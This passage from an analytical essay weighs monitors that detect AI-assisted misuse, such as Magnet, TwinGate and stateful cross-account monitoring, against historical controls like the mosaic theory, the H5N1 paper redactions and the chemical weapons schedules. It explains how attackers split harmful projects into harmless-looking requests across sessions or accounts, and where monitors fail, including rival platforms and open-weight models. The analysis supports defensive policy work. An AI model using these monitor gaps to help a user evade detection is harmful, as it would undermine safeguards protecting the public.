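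It is unclear how far the case applies to restricted knowledge in biology. Attacking 30 organisations generates a lot of activity, whereas someone might need only a dozen permitted answers to reach a restricted conclusion. A monitor would have to identify that user by the content of the requests, not by their number or speed.

### How much the history helps

Even within a single conversation, a user's earlier messages can help a detector. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), a detector that judged each message alone wrongly flagged 51.2% of harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of harmful ones. When it also had the user's earlier messages, it wrongly flagged 22.0% and missed 4.2%. Changing the detector's threshold would have reduced one kind of error only by increasing the other, so the drop in both suggests that the earlier messages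 helped. But the rate of false alarms would still be too high for a public service to interrupt every conversation the detector flagged.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) extended the record to a user's history of 10 to 400 requests. Their monitor keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious requests and gives them to a language model, which judges the user instead of any single request. They measured how often a detector ranked a malicious example above an innocent one, where guessing would be right half the time. Using the history raised this rate from 71% to 86% when a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was the judge, but only from 76% to 79% for a smaller model trained for the task. A history therefore seems to help most when the judge is good at reasoning about it.

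The innocent requests in that study came from WMDP questions, so the study is more relevant to specialists than a test with everyday conversations would be. However, false alarms could rise considerably when malicious users also made many ordinary requests.

Isak and Dressman's monitor, also called Magnet, resembles the theory of cuts in reverse. Experts list the components of each harmful project. For every session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and marks which listed components the user has obtained. Magnet adds these to the account's record and flags the account once the record contains a set share of any project's list.

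Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on 336 scenarios, drawn partly from real ChatGPT conversations. A monitor that checked each session separately detected 44.6% of the attacks, while Magnet detected 75.0% with what they describe as a moderate amount of computing. Another monitor, which kept only each user's 20 most suspicious messages, detected 72.0%, so most of the gain came from keeping a history rather than from Magnet's particular design. Like cuts, Magnet covers only the derivations that the experts have listed. Because components never leave the record, an innocent account can move closer to the threshold but never away from it.

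Both of these monitors assume that a user's requests all come from one account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its monitor scores how suspicious each conversation is and groups it with similar conversations from any account. When a conversation looks suspicious enough, or its group has accumulated enough evidence, a language model reads the related conversations together.

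Researchers hid attacks on computer systems among simulated ordinary traffic. With 100 ordinary conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of ordinary conversations. A monitor that read each conversation alone caught 55% at the same false alarm rate. To catch 85% of the attacks, the first monitor had to wrongly refuse something in 4.3% of ordinary conversations, compared with 9.0% for the second.

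Catching an attack late may be little better than missing it. The same study counted the harmful steps that attackers completed before detection, and counted a missed attack at its full length. In the slowest cases, the count fell from about 37 steps to about 25, which still leaves an attacker plenty of time. The monitoring added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic, because few requests needed the more intensive review.

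Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, used no account information. They trained a small model to place requests that serve the same malicious goal close together, even when the requests concern different subjects. The system blocks a new request if it lands close enough to any earlier request, whoever sent that one, unless the new request nearly repeats one the system has already allowed.

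Their collection contained 3.62 million requests, a tenth of which they reserved for testing. The system interrupted about 77% of the malicious goals and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. On average, it first intervened at the second or third request, when the attacker already had one or two answers. Waiting for three matching requests instead of one reduced detection to 51%. The system could handle more than 1,700 requests per second on four graphics processors. An earlier monitor that looked back over a fixed number of requests was much slower and wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless ones.

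Ignoring which account sent each request can be unfair to legitimate users, though. If a stranger asks about one component, the system could block an innocent person who later asks about another, when neither of them has the combination. This comes close to a concept-level restriction on whichever component people ask about second. Also, the harmless requests in the collection came from general sets of instructions and conversations, so the 0.2% figure may be too low for virologists.

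### Ten malicious accounts in a million

A false-alarm rate means little without an estimate of how rare malicious users are. Of the 1,000,000 accounts in the earlier example, 10 are malicious. A monitor that catches 90% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones would flag 9 malicious accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged accounts would be malicious. Overlooking how rare malicious users are is an example of the base-rate fallacy. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on rules for detecting intrusions, cites Stefan Axelsson's 2000 article on the fallacy.

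Suppose a second review of the flagged accounts keeps 90% of the malicious ones and 1% of the innocent ones. The result depends on whether the two reviews make the same mistakes.

| Accounts still flagged after | Malicious | Innocent | Chance that a flagged account is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor only | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Second review with independent mistakes | 8 | 10 | 45% |
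| Second review that shares 100 mistakes with the first | 8 | 109 | 7% |
| Second review that always agrees with the first | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

If the developer suspended every account that the first monitor flagged, it would shut out about 111 innocent users for each attacker. An independent second review would reduce this to about one, but would let roughly one more attacker through. The average loss of utility per user is tiny in both cases, but the loss probably won't fall on typical users. Suppose 2,000 of the accounts belong to virologists and security researchers, and all the false flags fall on them. The first monitor would flag half of these specialists, and the independent review would reduce that to 1 in 200.

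Two reviews share an error when the same feature of an innocent account causes both to flag it. In the third row of the table, 100 innocent accounts have such a feature, so the second review clears none of them. It clears all but 9 of the other 900 innocent accounts that the first review flagged. That leaves 109 wrongly flagged, more than ten times as many as if the reviews' mistakes were independent.

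Brown, Bhargav and colleagues used the same small language model for both stages of their monitor, so the stages probably share many errors, although the second has more context. A human reviewer may be more independent, but one who reads the same history and knows a machine flagged it can easily make the same mistake. New evidence, such as confirmation from the user's employer, would help more than a second opinion on the same evidence.

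The monitors in these studies would produce many more false alarms than the one in the example. If half of Magnet's 336 scenarios were attacks, its published scores imply it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the innocent ones. At that rate, it would flag nearly 36,000 innocent accounts in a million. In Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' larger test, harmful conversations were about 1,000 times as common as malicious accounts are in the example. Flags from either monitor would need a very selective second review before a developer could reasonably suspend anyone.

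Rates per request can also mislead because errors add up over many requests. If a system wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless requests, and its errors are independent, someone who makes 500 requests has a 63% chance of being blocked at least once. *Let Them Steal* (2026) examines this problem in a system that detects attempts to copy a model by questioning it. The system was tested on 500 simulated sessions of 50 harmless medical questions each, with a suspicion score that built up during each session. The most demanding legitimate users resembled students cramming for an exam, and their scores reached 0.57 at the 95th percentile, just below the threshold of 0.6. None of the user profiles set off a false alarm, but part of the score rises with the number of questions, so a longer session could push such a student over the threshold.

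The harm from a false alarm depends on what the developer does next. Withholding one answer harms a legitimate user much less than a ban does, and asking for proof of identity may harm them even less, if they can provide it. A developer could respond mildly to a first flag and ban accounts only after a review that uses new evidence.

### Blind spots and privacy

A provider can monitor only the activity on its own service. Anthropic acknowledges this in the case of GTG-1002. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that attackers may use different AI models at different stages. Nobody monitors an open-weight model that runs on a user's own computer.

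These gaps matter more for monitoring than they might for a ban on a single dangerous answer, because a monitor that flags only complete sets of components will miss a user who obtained one of them elsewhere. The developer can flag accounts that have only part of a set, but this will also catch more legitimate users. Providers could also pool their records, which would fill some of the gaps but expose every customer's history to more companies.

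Keeping long histories harms privacy even before anyone reviews them. According to CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*, the information at stake for businesses includes financial records, health data, confidential business plans and proprietary research. In the example, the provider has to keep the histories of 999,990 innocent accounts to look for 10 malicious ones. If people carry out the second review, they also read the histories of about 1,000 innocent users, even if they clear nearly all of them. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information and binds them to confidentiality, which reduces this harm but doesn't remove it.

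A shorter record protects privacy better but covers less. Anthropic's default of keeping Mythos data for 30 days, for example, would not cover a project spread over a year. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that storing requests indefinitely would violate privacy principles, so they tested smaller records, merging similar requests to save space. Their system worked nearly as well when its capacity was a quarter of the number of requests, but noticeably worse at 15% and much worse at 10%.

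Monitoring can also discourage legitimate work without flagging anyone, because people with secrets to protect may avoid asking questions that the provider will store and might read. False-alarm rates do not measure this effect, since they cover only the questions that users ask.

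## Case histories from government secrecy, scientific publication and chemical control

Governments had to deal with harmful things made from harmless parts long before AI developers did. They have restricted compilations of individually harmless facts in official records, they tried to restrict the details in two influenza papers, and they track quantities of industrial chemicals.

### Classifying a collection of unclassified facts

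In the United States, a document can be classified even if every fact in it is unclassified. Section 1.7(e) of the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the rules for classified information, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items. The compilation must reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013) repeats these conditions for NASA.

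Suppose a ministry publishes its canteen orders, overtime records and bookings at a nearby hotel. Nobody would bother to hide any one of these, but together they might reveal the date of a secret negotiation. Under a rule like this one, officials could classify a table that combines the three and leave the separate records public.

Restricting the combination should have very little effect on legitimate users, since anyone who needs the canteen orders can still have them. But an outsider with the same records can still make the same table. The rule mainly prevents the government from compiling the records for an adversary, which is useful if the adversary would otherwise have to search thousands of them without knowing which three matter. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the US Navy, under an earlier order with the same wording, told its classifiers to pay more attention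 to compilations.

The Federation of American Scientists' chapter *Classification of Compilations of Information* argues that because classification always has drawbacks, officials should reserve it for information that truly needs protection and that they can keep from an adversary. They may not be able to keep a compilation of public facts from an adversary. According to another passage hosted by the Federation, if unclassified items reveal a secret when assembled, officials should have classified some or all of those items from the start. Doing so protects the secret better, but people lose access to items they need for ordinary purposes.

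### The mosaic argument

US agencies use similar reasoning when someone requests records under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government documents. An agency may refuse to release a harmless item because it could become significant when someone combines it with others. Lawyers call this reasoning the mosaic theory, and David E. Pozen (2005) traced its history in the Yale Law Journal.

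This hurts legitimate users much more than the compilation rule does, because the agency withholds the component itself. A historian can't get even one harmless memo for an unrelated purpose. According to Just Security, the government has used the argument against such requests increasingly often since the attacks of September 2001.

In the abstract that Resource Connection (2005) reprinted, Pozen accepts the theory as "essentially valid" but objects that agencies have applied it in ways nobody can disprove. An agency need not identify the other items, or even know what they are. To refute the agency's claim, the requester would have to show that the record would reveal no secret when combined with anything an adversary might have. That is as hard as proving that a developer has listed every derivation of a restricted conclusion, and the requester has less information than the developer.

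Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, writes that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that governments usually offer it as an argument for doing something. Some facts do become dangerous in combination, but that does not make it likely that a particular memo will. Davis, a scholar of public information, contends in a Defense Media Network interview that the theory is ambiguous enough for governments to use it to justify withholding material.

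The government has two replies. The first is that the agency may have a broader view than the judge. A court passage quoted in emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* repeats the Supreme Court's observation that what "may seem trivial to the uninformed" can matter a great deal to someone with such a view. The second, described in WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, is that American analysts work out other countries' plans from scattered public information, so other countries can presumably do the same to the United States.

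Both replies are good reasons to take an agency's warning seriously, but neither gives a judge a way to tell a good warning from a bad one. The executive order has several safeguards against abuse, including a ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment (American Society of Access Professionals, 2019). If an agency wants to classify a record after someone has requested it, a senior official must take part personally or direct the decision, document by document. These rules address bad motives and careless decisions more than honest overestimates of risk.

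Pozen proposes that judges examine mosaic claims more closely. An agency could, for example, tell a judge in private which conclusion it fears and which other items would lead to it. Some real dangers would fail this test because agencies can't always foresee the combination, but the requirement would at least make mosaic claims refutable.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The government went further in 1979, when it tried to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Freelance writer Howard Morland wrote the article and, according to the case summary on LSD.Law, claimed to have compiled it entirely from publicly available sources. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the article's accuracy. The department concluded that the article contained "Restricted Data", a category defined in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and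 the government went to court.

*United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) began on March 9, when the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily barred publication of a magazine article. According to EBSCO, expert witnesses agreed that the article was accurate but disagreed about the harm it could do. The government's witnesses thought it could help others build a bomb, while the magazine's witnesses thought scientists already knew everything in it.

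Later that month, Judge Robert Warren replaced the temporary order with a preliminary injunction. Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* reports his reasoning that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a mistaken ruling against the government might open the way to nuclear annihilation.

Put like this, the choice hardly depends on the evidence. If one possible mistake is annihilation, even a tiny chance of it seems to justify an injunction, and the same reasoning would justify suppressing almost anything about nuclear weapons. The decision should depend on how much the article would have raised the chance of a catastrophe. That depends on what a hostile government already knew and what else it needed, because building a weapon takes far more than knowing how it works.

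The magazine soon asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to lift the injunction, arguing that newly published articles had made it pointless. In September, before the courts had given a final answer, a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* then published the article.

The injunction delayed one article by more than six months and set a precedent that other publishers could reasonably fear. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* describes it as one of the few American court decisions to prevent publication of a story.

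If Morland's account of his sources is accurate, someone without access to secrets can assemble something that a government considers restricted. The case also shows that a combination is hard to restrict after someone has made it. The government could silence one author, but not everyone who could read the same sources, and its lawsuit publicly signaled that the article contained something important. A developer faces a milder version of this problem when a refusal reveals that a question is sensitive.

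### The influenza papers

The authorities had more control over two influenza papers submitted to journals in 2011, because the papers were still unpublished. Both concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in the United States and Japan had submitted the other to *Nature*. Each team had produced viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study human influenza.

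The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. In December 2011, the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board described this recommendation as unprecedented in the life sciences. It was not binding, but the government agreed with it and promised to set up secure access for people with a legitimate need for the details. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) collects these official statements.

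The promise was essential because the details also had legitimate uses. Health officials who monitor influenza wanted to know which changes in the virus to look for. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) recounts that the journal editors would consider leaving the details out only if these officials could still get them.

GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) describes how export law then created an unexpected obstacle. Countries restrict the export of information that could help someone make weapons, but they normally exempt basic research if the researchers share their results openly. When the two teams agreed to limit distribution to protect the public, they lost the exemption. They could no longer legally discuss the work freely with colleagues abroad, including some of the people who most needed the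 information. Even the international experts advising the board needed special licences to read the new drafts, which they received on paper and had to hand back.

In February 2012, the World Health Organization brought 22 people together to look for a practical solution. In their report, which the National Academies reprint, they concluded that withholding the details was not viable. They could find no quick way to share the details confidentially with laboratories around the world. Some also pointed out that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what the journals had omitted, because the methods were not new and biomedical researchers used them widely.

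This second objection applies the claim about harmless parts to a real case. The components were standard laboratory methods that medicine could not do without, so nobody proposed restricting them. An expert would have learned from the published conclusion that the work was possible, and could have supplied much of the rest. The redaction would have done more to hinder people without that expertise, though they would also have been less able to use the full paper.

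When the board met again in late March, it had the revised papers, new data and a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, that the data might help health officials, and that secrecy could damage international cooperation on influenza. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse and that health officials were in no position to benefit from it soon.

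It is hard to tell how much the failure to arrange selective access contributed to this reversal. Michael Imperiale, a member of the board, told NPR that officials had ruled out sharing the details with only some people. The board therefore had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing useful to health officials. But most members also thought the revised papers were less dangerous, and the board said it would have had to reconsider if they had contained more directly enabling information. The reversal is therefore weaker evidence against withholding details than it might appear.

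The Dutch government still required an export licence. Fouchier at first refused to apply, arguing that a licence for a scientific paper would set a precedent for censorship, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He later applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. If he had published without it, he could have faced up to six years in prison, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). *Science* published his paper in June and, emptywheel reports, made the whole issue free to read.

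The legal dispute lasted three years longer than the scientific one. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that in 2013 a Dutch court upheld the licence requirement and ruled that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their work counts as basic research. An appeal court annulled the ruling in 2015, but only because Fouchier had already obtained his licence, so the lower court should never have heard the case. The appeal therefore did not settle whether other Dutch scientists would need a licence to publish similar papers.

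The attempt to withhold the details delayed legitimate users by about six months and caused them considerable legal trouble. Influenza researchers also agreed in January 2012 to pause some of their experiments for 60 days. They later extended the pause, which was still in force when the board wrote its November report. The pause was a response to the danger of the research as well as to the dispute about publication, so the redactions were not its only cause.

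In November, the NSABB still described distribution decisions as binary, because a government could leave research open or classify it but had no working arrangement in between. Vetted access to AI models avoids one of the practical difficulties, which is that a journal prints the same article for everyone. A company that runs a model can give different users different answers, record those answers and withdraw access later. The company still can't stop an approved scientist from forwarding an answer, and export law may apply to answers that cross borders.

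### The three schedules

Of the three cases, the Chemical Weapons Convention interferes least with legitimate users. Many chemicals that could go into a weapon also go into ordinary products, and industry uses some of them in enormous quantities. The treaty therefore bans chemical weapons but only monitors most of the chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty, lists the chemicals in its *Annex on Chemicals*.

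The annex divides the listed chemicals into three schedules, using criteria that include the danger a chemical poses and how much legitimate use it has. Schedule 1 is for dangerous chemicals with little or no permitted use. Schedule 2 is for those that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for those that industry may make in large quantities. In the language of cuts, Schedule 1 contains the dispensable components and Schedule 3 the indispensable ones.

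The strictness of control follows the same order. The table gives the annual amounts at which a site must declare its activities and becomes liable to routine inspection. The figures for Schedules 2 and 3 come from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, and those for unlisted chemicals from the *Thresholds* page of India's authority for the Convention (NACWC).

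| Chemicals | Declaration required above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Separate, stricter rules | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some types | 200 tonnes |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a site that makes 25 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year has nothing to declare. A site that makes 100 tonnes must declare what it makes and why, and one that makes 500 tonnes must do the same and may also be inspected. A company that only buys and uses the chemical does not have to make this declaration, because the Schedule 3 thresholds apply to production. All of them can continue their work, which a ban on the chemical would prevent.

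The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits the burden of inspections. Under its rules for Schedule 3 chemicals, an inspection lasts at most 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, the country gets at least 120 hours' notice, and no site receives more than two routine inspections a year. Each country also has a yearly limit, which covers both these sites and those with unlisted chemicals: three inspections plus 5% of the declared sites, or 20 inspections, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites would therefore receive at most eight routine inspections a year. Mixtures that contain only a little of a listed chemical are generally exempt from declaration.

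The rules block some legitimate buyers rather than just delaying them. Member states may not send Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside the treaty, whatever the buyer's purpose. They may send Schedule 3 chemicals there only with a certificate stating who will use them, for what purposes, and that they will not be passed on.

These allowances also leave gaps, because a site below a threshold can hold enough of a chemical to be useful to a terrorist, even if it would be of little use to an army. The treaty deals with this partly by defining a chemical weapon by its purpose, so making one from an unlisted chemical, or in a small quantity, is still illegal. It also allows special inspections beyond the routine ones. The treaty, which is still in force, shows that governments can monitor an indispensable component without taking it away from the people who need it, though we can't tell from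 its rules how many weapons it has prevented.

### Counting and copying

This works because chemicals are physical. If a plant declares that it made 500 tonnes of a chemical, sold 480 and kept 15, inspectors can look at the records and tanks and ask what happened to the other 5. For Schedule 2 chemicals, one of the inspectors' stated aims is to check that nobody has diverted any to a prohibited purpose.

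Shipments provide a second check, because both countries report them. If one declares exporting 40 tonnes and the other declares importing 35, somebody has to explain the difference. The explanation is often innocent. According to a WTO publication, countries reported their trade in different ways, and in 2008 the treaty's members had to agree that an import means a physical movement of chemicals into a country's territory or control.

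Knowledge leaves no such gap in the accounts, because the original is still there after someone copies a file or remembers an answer. A provider can count the requests that reach its own service, but not the copies that people make of the answers. A 30-tonne threshold also has no sensible equivalent, because a second copy of an answer adds nothing to the danger from a person who already has the first. A factory that needs a chemical has to keep buying it, which gives inspectors many chances to notice, whereas a person needs to learn a fact only once.

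For the same reason, the Convention can publish its lists of dangerous chemicals and their precursors without creating too much risk. Someone who learns from them what to look for still has to obtain the material. A restriction on knowledge of chemistry or biology is therefore rarely the only barrier, and governments can sometimes protect the public with less harm to research by controlling materials and equipment than by withholding facts that researchers need. This protection is much weaker in computer security, because a working attack is itself information and the attacker may need only an ordinary computer to use it.
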